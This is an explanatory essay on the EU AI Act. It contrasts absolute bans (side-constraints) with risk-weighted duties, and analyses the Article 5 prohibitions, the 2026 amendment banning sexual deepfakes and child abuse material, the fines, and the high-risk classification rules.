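# Deontic side-constraints and risk-weighted regulation in AI law

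## Two ways for the law to limit an AI system

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The Act bans some AI practices regardless of their benefits and allows many others on conditions that get stricter as the risk rises.

Both kinds of limit apply to hiring. The Act bars employers from using software that infers a job applicant's emotions from their face or voice during an interview. It allows software that reads and ranks applicants' CVs, but puts a list of duties on the employer and the tool's maker.

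The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, and the European Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, traces the ban mainly to the imbalance of power between workers or students and the institutions over them. The Act's preamble also cites the technology's poor scientific basis. Medical and safety uses are exempt. The ban does not cover a shop that reads its customers' faces for signs of anger, but the shop's system is "high-risk", the Act's label for systems it permits subject to listed duties. CV-ranking tools are also high-risk. They fall under point 4(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, and the European Commission gives the example of an employment agency whose software ranks jobseekers for each vacancy.

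Suppose the vendor of the interview software could prove that it picked better staff than human interviewers do. That would be no defence.

### Side-constraints, risk and balancing

The philosopher Robert Nozick named this kind of limit a "side-constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side-constraint limits what anyone may do, even when breaking it would produce more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a killer who is about to murder three people. A bystander can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. On Nozick's view, the bystander may not kill that person, even though three murders are worse than one.

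Someone who cares a great deal about rights could still disagree, because if the goal is to minimize rights violations, the bystander should kill. Nozick called that position a "utilitarianism of rights", and a University at Buffalo reading guide contrasts it with his own view that rights are "side constraints upon the actions to be done". His reason was that people are separate. A patient who endures an hour at the dentist benefits later herself, but when one person suffers so that others gain, no one both suffers and benefits. *Consequentializing Constraints*, a philosophy paper, describes such constraints as absolute, though Nozick left open whether they may be broken to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

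The idea changes somewhat when it is written into a statute. Nozick's constraints bind people before any parliament exists, whereas a statutory ban binds because a legislature passed it, and the legislators may have done so after weighing costs and benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, puts the banned practices at the top of a four-level scale under the heading "Unacceptable risk", which makes a ban sound like the strictest form of risk regulation. A legal ban works as a side-constraint because the legislators did any weighing once, for everybody, and a company subject to the ban cannot justify breaking it by citing the benefits.

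Risk-weighted regulation leaves some of the weighing open. Its duties depend on how probable and how severe a harm is, and often on the benefits and the costs of control. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition doesn't include benefits, but they are relevant elsewhere in the Act, for instance in its stated aim of supporting innovation.

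Balancing means deciding by comparing the weight of competing rights or interests, in one case or in a class of cases. Before the ban existed, the Hungarian data protection authority applied balancing to emotion recognition in a 2022 case about Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority applied the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and called for a separate balancing of interests for the employees because of their subordinate position. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, but it had to weigh the bank's interest in the analysis first. An employer facing the ban today cannot argue that its interest should be weighed.

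### Rules and standards

None of this settles how precisely the lawmakers write the limit down. A rule is a legal command that has most of its content before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard gets most of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator decides whether a driver's speed was "reasonable". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built an economic analysis on this difference in timing and kept it apart from the question of how simple or detailed a law is. A rule can run to forty pages. (Harmonised standards are a different thing altogether: technical documents that standards bodies write, and that a company can follow to earn a presumption that it complies.)

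So there are two distinctions, and they are independent of each other. All four combinations exist.

| | Written as a rule | Written as a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Side-constraint | No building of facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV (Article 5(1)(e)) | No manipulative techniques that "appreciably" impair informed choice and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm (Article 5(1)(a)) |
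| Risk-weighted | Extra duties for a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train (Article 51) | A duty to take reasonable care, as in the law of negligence |

The scraping ban, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reprints, leaves judges fairly little to interpret. The word "untargeted" is unclear in borderline cases, but a company about to harvest faces from the whole internet knows that the ban applies to it. The manipulation ban leaves more open. Its text, as *Prohibited AI Practices* gives it, depends on whether a technique "appreciably" impairs a decision and is "reasonably likely" to cause "significant" harm, and nobody can be sure what those words require until authorities and courts have applied them to cases. Although this harm threshold involves a judgment about probability and severity, the ban is not risk-weighted and stays in the top row, because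 a practice's advantages do not count once it crosses the threshold.

The compute threshold in the bottom row is a proxy for risk. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so the Act presumes that a model above the threshold deserves closer control. A developer can check its own records to see whether a model exceeds it. Reasonable care has no numerical threshold, because how much care is enough depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on what the precautions would have cost.

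The two kinds of limit overlap a little. The 2026 amendment added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids outright the supply of a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. It also forbids supply if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For the maker of a general image generator, this second rule works much like a duty of care, even though it sits in the article on prohibitions.

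### Why the two distinctions need to stay apart

Both bans and risk-based laws can take the form of clear, fixed rules. The compute threshold, for example, is risk-based and bans nothing, but it is clear and quite inflexible. People regularly defend bans as "bright lines" that tell companies where they stand. This is an argument for rules in general, so wanting certainty alone is not a reason to want a side-constraint. People who praise risk-based law for its flexibility make a similar mistake, because that flexibility comes from standards.

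The Future of Privacy Forum finds the scope of the emotion ban unclear at the edges. Fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, mood might be, and predicting that an angry student is about to turn violent could count as inferring an emotion or an intention. But the high-risk category also depends on what counts as emotion recognition, so replacing the ban with a risk-weighted duty would leave most of this uncertainty in place. The uncertainty is therefore not a good reason to reject absolute limits on AI.

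In its guidance *Prohibited practices*, the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes the banned practices as ones that "inherently violate fundamental rights", but also says that applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment. These statements are consistent because the assessment determines whether a particular system is an instance of a banned practice. It concerns the facts and the meaning of the article's words, and need not include the system's benefits.

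Exceptions are a harder problem for treating the bans as side-constraints. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the bans into absolute and relative ones. An exception that lawmakers fix in advance, like the medical one for emotion recognition, only narrows a ban, which can still be a side-constraint within its narrower scope. But the Commission's guidelines confine the medical exception to what is strictly necessary and proportionate, and judging proportionality is a form of weighing. Deciding whether the ban applies therefore involves some balancing, which serves to keep the exception small.

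### The structure of the AI Act

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart, meaning that it treats AI systems as goods that must be safe before they reach the market. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices under ten letters, although the Commission counts nine because it treats the two new ones as one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the list "somewhat random", and social scoring, face scraping and crime prediction indeed share no single obvious feature.

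Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and others stand alone in sensitive fields such as hiring, exams, credit and policing (Annex III). The makers of both kinds must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and reach adequate accuracy and security. The Commission can update the list in Annex III without a new law. Smuha points out that it cannot update the list of bans this way, so the two new bans required an amending regulation.

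Transparency duties apply to systems that might deceive people. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must carry a mark. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones. For example, a shop that lawfully runs emotion recognition on its customers must also tell them. Systems outside all these groups face almost no new requirements, apart from a light duty on companies to support their staff's AI literacy. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, or research before a product reaches the market.

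The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, separately from this scheme. The Commission's first draft left them out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that these provisions cover models, while the rest of the Act covers systems, meaning the finished applications that people use. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the models, testing them adversarially and reporting serious incidents.

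Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The firm that sells the CV-ranking tool is a provider, and the employer that uses it is a deployer. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company is the provider of that model.

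The bans applied first but became enforceable only six months later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because, the law firm Cooley reports, the harmonised standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
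| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; enforcement of the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for new systems; enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools (before the amendment: 2 August 2026) |
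| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (before the amendment: 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

In December 2026, the ban on reading applicants' emotions is in force, but the duties for tools that rank them are still a year away. The Act also exempts ranking tools that are on the market before December 2027 from the high-risk duties, unless their design changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. The new bans have no exemption for systems already on sale.

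### Partial inspectability

Both kinds of limit assume that somebody can find out what a system does, which is only partly true of AI. Partial inspectability means that a regulator, and often the developer too, can sample a model's behaviour but cannot establish everything it would do. Developers train a model by adjusting its "learnable parameters", in the Act's phrase, to fit the data, and they learn by trial how it behaves. The European Commission gives as a reason for the Act that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, such as turning down a job applicant. A tester who runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, which still allows up to a thousand failures in a million uses. Even that holds only if the trials resemble real use, and *Regulating autonomous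 and agentic AI* doubts that a developer can predict how the risks of its model will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The developer has most of the knowledge that exists, including which tests it ran, what they found and what a better safeguard would have cost. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order access to the systems it supervises and demand explanations of them, which can bring out what the developer has kept to itself but not what the developer doesn't know either.

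This problem affects some of the table's four boxes more than others. An inspector can check from files and server logs how a company built its face database, and the developer's accounts show how much compute a training run used. But whether a chatbot "appreciably" impairs its users' decisions depends on what it does in future conversations, and how much care its maker ought to have taken also depends largely on those conversations.

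## How the AI Act's prohibitions are built

How hard a ban is to enforce depends partly on what an authority has to prove. Under the ban on scraping faces, it must show that a company collected images from the internet or security cameras without targeting specific people, and that the images went into a facial recognition database. Under the ban on manipulation, it must show that a system used a manipulative technique, that the technique changed somebody's decision, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. Both bans are in Article 5 and carry the same maximum fine.

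Each ban names an act, such as selling a system or using it, and describes what the system does or is for. Some also set a threshold of harm, and nearly all the bans exclude some cases. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act, prints all ten bans.

### Selling, installing and using

A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, count online access, downloads and systems inside physical products as supply. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own. This covers software that is never sold, such as a scoring tool that a public authority builds for itself to predict fraud among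 recipients of household allowances. "Use" is broader still, covering any later deployment, including as one component of a larger service, and any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, even if the provider could not have foreseen it.

The ban on emotion recognition at work therefore binds an employer even if the supplier's contract rules out workplace use, and whether or not the supplier has also broken the law. Four of the bans (crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation) apply to putting a system into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose", which gives some protection to a firm that supplies a more general tool. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret each party's responsibilities proportionately, considering who in the supply chain can best prevent the practice. So even before the 2026 amendment, the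 Commission's reading of Article 5 allowed some judgment about what precautions a provider could reasonably take.

The ban on live biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance as they pass a camera, covers only the use of such systems. A company may sell one to police forces across the EU, but the police need a legal ground to use it.

The Act's general exclusions also limit Article 5. The national security exclusion depends on what a system is for, not who runs it. A private firm that identifies faces in real time for an intelligence agency is outside the Act, but it has to comply if it also offers the product to police. The research exclusion lets a developer test manipulative techniques in the laboratory, but it does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a city trying out face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. Purely personal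 use is also exempt, such as a camera that recognises visitors at someone's front door. However, the European Commission does not treat criminal activity as purely personal, so this exemption may not cover people who make sexual deepfakes at home.

### Ten bans, from the strictest to the loosest

The table sorts the bans roughly by how much room they leave for argument about a particular case.

| Ban (letter in Article 5(1)) | Harm or effect an authority must show | What the ban leaves out |
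|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases (e) | None | Nothing |
| Biometric categorisation by race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation (g) | None | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data; categorising such data in law enforcement |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education (f) | None | Medical and safety purposes |
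| Predicting that a person will commit a crime (d) | None | Predictions that do not rest solely on profiling or personality; support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Child sexual abuse material (bb) | None | Uses that national law permits, such as police work; systems not meant for it that have adequate safeguards |
| Sexual deepfakes (ba) | None | Consent; systems not meant for it that have adequate safeguards |
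| Social scoring (c) | Bad treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Scores that lead to neither |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation (b) | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm that is actual or reasonably likely | Influence below that threshold |
| Manipulation and deception (a) | As for (b), plus an impaired ability to decide | Influence below that threshold |
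| Live biometric identification by police in public places (h) | None | Three listed objectives, if strictly necessary and authorised |

The ban on scraping facial images is the closest the Act comes to a pure side-constraint. A company that scrapes faces from social media cannot defend itself by showing that its database has been used to find kidnapped children, and no other purpose would make the scraping lawful.

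The bans on categorisation and emotion recognition have no harm test either, but each exempts some uses. The emotion recognition ban exempts safety uses, which gives providers a reason to describe their products as safety tools if they can. An employer might say that it monitors drivers' voices for stress to prevent accidents, and an authority would then have to decide whether safety is the real purpose.

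The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction. Police may not use software to rate a man as a likely burglar based solely on his personality profile. They may use software to support a human assessment of whether he took part in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission also excludes predictions about places, companies and merely administrative offences from the ban. Forecasting burglaries on a street is therefore allowed, even though it may lead to more policing of the people who live there.

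The ban on social scoring includes a proportionality test. One of the ban's two branches covers treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to a person's behaviour or its gravity. The test compares the treatment with the behaviour, so a company cannot defend a harsh penalty merely by showing that scoring is profitable. But "unjustified" is vague, and a company will naturally offer its aims as the justification. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, carries a borderline example of a permitted practice, in which an online shop gives faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little. This is acceptable if the rewards are fair and other customers keep the standard options. If the shop passed its scores to landlords, who then turned away tenants who often returned purchases, the other branch of the ban would apply, because the treatment would be unrelated to the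 context in which the shop collected the data.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation require the most proof. Under point (a), the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. People must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Point (b) requires that the system exploit a vulnerability, rather than impair people's ability to decide. Only point (a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a system that tricks a million people out of two euros each may have caused significant harm under (a), but it is harder to see how it could have under (b).

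Neither ban covers ordinary persuasion, or manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the list of bans, AI that helps fraudsters, for example by imitating a relative, may fall under these bans if the victim's financial loss is significant and has a plausible causal link to the system. The most harmful self-help chatbots may also be covered. Both conclusions are tentative, and the Commission plans to watch how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm.

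Live biometric identification is at the bottom of the table because its exceptions amount to a permit system. Police may use it to search for missing persons or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The use must be strictly necessary and may only confirm the identity of a person the police are already looking for. Before they start, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may begin without permission but must request it within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete everything.

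The judge has to consider both the harm if the police do not use the system and the consequences for everyone's rights if they do, taking into account the seriousness, probability and scale of each. This is case-by-case balancing. *Prohibited AI Practices* describes Article 5 as a "top-down approach to risk", in which the legislators do the assessment. That description fits the ban on scraping, but for live identification the legislators only set a default prohibition and chose who can authorise exceptions.

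This ban is also more absolute in some countries than in others. Police can use the exceptions only where a member state has passed a law allowing them, and a state may allow all, some or none. Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements in EU police and justice matters, may decide not to apply this ban at all.

### Where the bans on sexual deepfakes came from

For its first review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had gathered between January 2024 and May 2025, largely from news reports. Some involved systems that make sexual images of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these systems. Those bans concern leading people into harmful behaviour, whereas a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her is harmed without doing anything herself.

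When the Commission consulted member states on the list of prohibited practices in May 2025, most of those at the meeting saw no need for amendments, and nine confirmed this in writing. The bans had been in force for three months, and there was little experience of how they worked. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter very large numbers of photographs of women, and of some children, so that they appeared undressed. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

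By February, Spain had proposed a new ban. It had to fit into the Digital Omnibus, a simplification law that the EU was then negotiating and that appealed to several governments mainly because it would postpone the high-risk duties. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records some member states' written reactions. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to hold up the Omnibus, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to analyse the proposal. Ireland backed a ban on systems that enable such material and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia was also in favour but worried about duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding prohibited practices, saying that new bans would complicate the negotiations and push the adoption of the Omnibus closer to August 2026, when companies would otherwise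 face the high-risk duties.

The supporters got their ban, and Finland's deadline was narrowly met. According to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise text on 13 May. A week later the Commission adopted its review, in which it noted a "potential regulatory gap" for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The European Parliament and Council completed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in time for it to enter into force on 27 July. The new bans began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

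In the amendment's preamble, the European Parliament and Council call non-consensual intimate material a form of sexual violence, particularly against women, and note that AI makes the abuse possible at scale. Another reason they give is to clarify the obligations of providers and deployers.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The person must look realistic but the setting need not, so the point covers a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Paragraph 1b exempts changes to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it, that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity. Point (bb) refers to the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on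 child sexual abuse. It has no consent exception, and the only defence is one under national law for people who handle such material with legal authority.

### Three systems under Article 5(1a)

Paragraph 1a narrows both points, which look unconditional when read alone, to systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it without adequate safeguards. The second category covers a system only if users can get the material without significant technical modification. Safeguards are adequate only if they reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

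Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is determined by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If an app is advertised as a way to undress people in photographs, that is its intended purpose, and no filter or warning label can exempt it from the prohibition. If the provider says the app serves only adults who want pictures of themselves, the European Parliament and Council expect the provider to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box in which the uploader ticks "I have permission" would hardly be enough, since it relies on the uploader's own word.

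A more careful provider could call the same app a "figure drawing assistant" and never mention undressing. The intended purpose would then be arguable, but the app would still fall under the other branch. Its design makes the outcome foreseeable, anyone can reproduce that outcome, and the app has no safeguards because they would make it useless.

The app's users are also at risk, because someone who uploads a colleague's photo uses the system for the forbidden purpose. If he does it at home for his own amusement, he may claim the exemption for personal use, and the Act's definition of a deployer supports that claim. But the Commission considers that crime is never purely personal. On that view, the exemption would fail wherever national law makes the picture a crime. The Commission took this position before the ban existed, and a court could decide otherwise. Individuals seem more likely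 to face prosecution under criminal law than enforcement under the Act. The European Parliament and Council leave prosecution open, but require states to respect the rule against punishing the same conduct twice where the penalties under the Act and national law are both criminal in nature.

The second case is a general image generator that a company runs on its own servers behind filters. Nobody intends it for sexual deepfakes, but it has learned from millions of pictures what bodies look like, and some users will certainly try to make them, so the outcome is foreseeable. If certain prompts produce such images repeatedly, the outcome is also reproducible. Whether the system is prohibited then depends on its safeguards. The amendment's preamble mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures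 are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. They must also withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, such as describing the picture indirectly.

Suppose that users make a million attempts in a month and the filters stop 99.99% of them, so a hundred images get through. Under the preamble, the company may well have reduced the likelihood enough. But the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter, and a preamble can help judges interpret an article but cannot override it. The company also has to correct misuse once it knows about it. It would be in a much worse position if all hundred images came from one trick that users had reported weeks earlier than if they came from a hundred different tricks.

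Showing that the safeguards work is difficult in practice. The natural test is to attack the system and see what it produces, which for child abuse material means trying to produce something illegal. Under the preamble, such tests are a legitimate use, but the exception in point (bb) depends on a defence under national law. A developer in a country without a suitable defence would have to prove that its filters are adequate without running such tests.

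An open-weight model is harder to judge. Its developer publishes the learnable parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. If the safeguard is a separate filter that checks each image before showing it, a user can remove it by deleting a few lines of code, which hardly looks like significant technical modification. To comply, the developer would have to build the protection into the model itself, mainly by removing nudity and pictures of children from the training data or by training the model to refuse. Users can undo this too, by training the model further on pictures they choose. The amendment does not define "significant", and many cases may depend on whether such retraining qualifies. An expert might retrain the model in an afternoon, and a beginner could download a version that someone else has retrained. Someone who retrains the model and publishes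 it for generating prohibited images would be a provider with a forbidden intended purpose, at least if they do so in the course of business.

A developer cannot recall copies of an open model after releasing it. The European Parliament and Council recognise this. They require corrective measures only to be reasonable for the specific system, given how the provider releases it, and they explicitly mention open-source releases. This can be read as a concession to open models, since their developers can do less after release. It could also mean that a developer who gives up later control has to do more before release. The article supports this stricter reading somewhat better, because it requires reliable prevention from every provider.

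It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model's parameters published on their own, since Article 5 covers systems and not models. A developer who publishes only the parameters might argue that the ban applies to whoever turns them into an application. The preamble's mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators expected the ban to cover some of them, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices. But the ban applies much more clearly to releases that include software to run the model, as many do.

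### Is it still a ban?

The safeguard clause arguably weakens the ban for general systems. If a generator makes child abuse images, its provider has not broken the law as long as its safeguards were reasonable. "State of the art" ties the required level to what the industry can currently do, so mediocre filters may pass if everyone's filters are mediocre. Because people want general image generators, the law accepts some residual risk of material that it describes as a grave threat to children. No other ban in Article 5 gives the provider such a defence in its text. A company that scrapes faces, for example, can't defend itself by showing that it had good anti-scraping software.

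The European Parliament and Council describe the bans as justified interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defend the bans as proportionate partly because providers of systems not meant for the material need only take reasonable and adequate measures. On this account, the safeguard clause is there to keep the bans from restricting those freedoms too much.

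The argument on the other side starts from the point that a model can only be partly inspected. If a single forbidden picture made it illegal to supply a model, no provider of a capable general model could know that it was complying, and the ban on deepfakes would become a ban on image generators. The preamble rules that out, since the prohibition is not supposed to stop providers from developing the technical capability. A comparison with scraping is also a bit unfair, because a company decides whether to scrape, while the provider of a general model does not decide what a stranger types into it. The ban remains as strict as its wording suggests for those who do decide, namely the user with a victim in mind and the company that sells undressing as a service.

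This argument is convincing, but it does not show that a duty of reasonable care was the only ban a general provider could obey. Legislators could have prohibited things that a provider controls and an inspector can check, such as training on any sexual imagery or offering public tools that edit photographs of real people's bodies. Providers could comply with either ban, but the bans would also prevent lawful uses such as medical illustration, virtual fitting rooms and some art, several of which the preamble expressly protects. Legislators therefore had to decide how much lawful use to give up for a stricter limit, and they chose to give up little.

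The remaining duty for general providers is risk-weighted, though narrower than ordinary negligence. A provider can argue about which safeguards were reasonable for its system, and probably about what they would have cost, but it has no obvious way to argue that its generator's usefulness outweighs a few thousand forbidden images.

### Fines

A company that breaks any of the ten bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Pingen (2025) reports the same maximum for the original eight bans. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher of the two figures applies to most companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of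 €2 million a fine of up to €140,000.

Small mid-caps are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm. The 2026 amendment gave them the lower of the two maximum fines for most other breaches, such as failing to mark synthetic images, but not for prohibited practices. A medium-sized firm with a turnover of €40 million therefore faces at most €2.8 million for selling a nudify app, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million faces up to €35 million, more than half its turnover. The legislators evidently did not want to be lenient about the bans, yet they kept the lower maximum for smaller firms, even though a very small firm can make a nudify app.

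These are maximums. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and states must consider the economic viability of small firms when they set them. An authority that could not weigh a practice's benefits when deciding whether it was illegal still has to decide what fine is proportionate. (How likely a fine is, and whether it deters anyone, depends on detection.)

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, enforces the bans for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. To make a company obey a decision, the Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day. It can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case. The provision on commitments does not exclude prohibited practices,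 so a provider under investigation for inadequate deepfake safeguards could promise better ones and avoid a finding that it broke the ban. That might be a sensible outcome for a general image generator, but it is hard to think of any commitment short of closing down that would be adequate for a dedicated nudify app.

Authorities could begin to enforce the first eight bans in August 2025 according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but in August 2026 according to the Commission's review. Both dates have a basis in the Act, because the chapter on penalties began to apply in 2025 and the chapter with the main powers of investigation a year later. A company could in theory have been liable to a fine twelve months before most authorities had the Act's own powers to investigate it.

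### Reviewing the list

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether the bans and the list of stand-alone high-risk uses need changing, and to report to Parliament and Council. This duty lasts as long as the Commission holds its delegated powers under the Act, which run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or Council objects.

The Act sets criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list. A new use must pose a risk at least equal to those already listed, and the Commission must consider factors such as the extent of the harm and how widely the system is likely to be used. The Act sets no such criteria for adding bans, so the Commission had to infer two conditions from the Act's rationale. A practice not already on the list must undermine EU values or Charter rights, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. Neither condition mentions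 probability or severity, the two components of risk in the Act's own definition. That omission is notable for a list labelled "unacceptable risk", and it fits the idea of a side-constraint better than the label does.

In practice, though, the test was more like a risk assessment than it appears. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than a tenth proposed new bans. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission declined for now because it had no evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people there. Those duties did not yet apply, so there could be no evidence that they had failed. One member state suggested banning AI meant to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws covered the risk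 well enough, but will keep monitoring it. It also judged that voice clones in consumer products and invented personas for political messages did not meet the threshold for a ban.

Both conditions are for adding bans. For high-risk uses, the Act also has a test for removal. The Commission can take a use off the list if it no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The yearly review has no similar test for lifting a ban under Article 5. If someone developed emotion recognition that worked well and that employees liked, Parliament and Council could still repeal the ban, but the review as the Commission has designed it would not prompt them to.

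## How risk-weighted regulation works

A company wants to sell software that reads the CVs for a vacancy and gives recruiters a "top five". The tool doesn't record interviews or infer emotions, so none of the bans in Article 5 applies, but the high-risk rules do. Lawmakers decide which uses count as high-risk, and the provider makes most of the judgments after that. It may claim that its own product is an exception, and if it cannot, it has to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable.

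### Getting onto the list

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of a harm's probability and its severity, but the Act doesn't say how to combine them. Two companies could therefore agree on how likely and how severe a harm is and still disagree about the risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method in the Commission's impact assessment or its later guidelines either.

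The company with the CV ranker doesn't need a method to find out whether its tool is on the list, since Annex III names recruitment and selection. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the intended purpose matters at this stage, even if recruiters are free to override every ranking. The Commission explains that recruitment is listed because it is the main way into the labour market and because employers have far more power and information than applicants.

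Lawmakers weighed risks and benefits when they wrote the list of high-risk uses, and the Commission has to do so again whenever it adds one. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reprints the conditions in Article 7, which first requires that the new use belong to an area already in Annex III. The article's criteria for assessing the risk include how far people depend on the outcome, how easily it can be reversed, and how large and likely the system's benefits are. These benefits are weighed for a whole class of tools at once. As with the bans, a single provider can't reopen the weighing for its own product, though the consequence of being listed differs from that of being banned.

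### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider assesses this itself. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four conditions, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

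It is unclear how much judgment this leaves to the provider. Gasiola and colleagues read the four conditions as signs that the risk is insignificant, and think the provider must assess its system's actual risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat the conditions as exhaustive, with no separate risk test. Under the guidelines, a system that meets one condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none is high-risk. The wording of the article supports this reading fairly well, since it says that the exemption applies where any of the conditions is met, though it doesn't say "only" there. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

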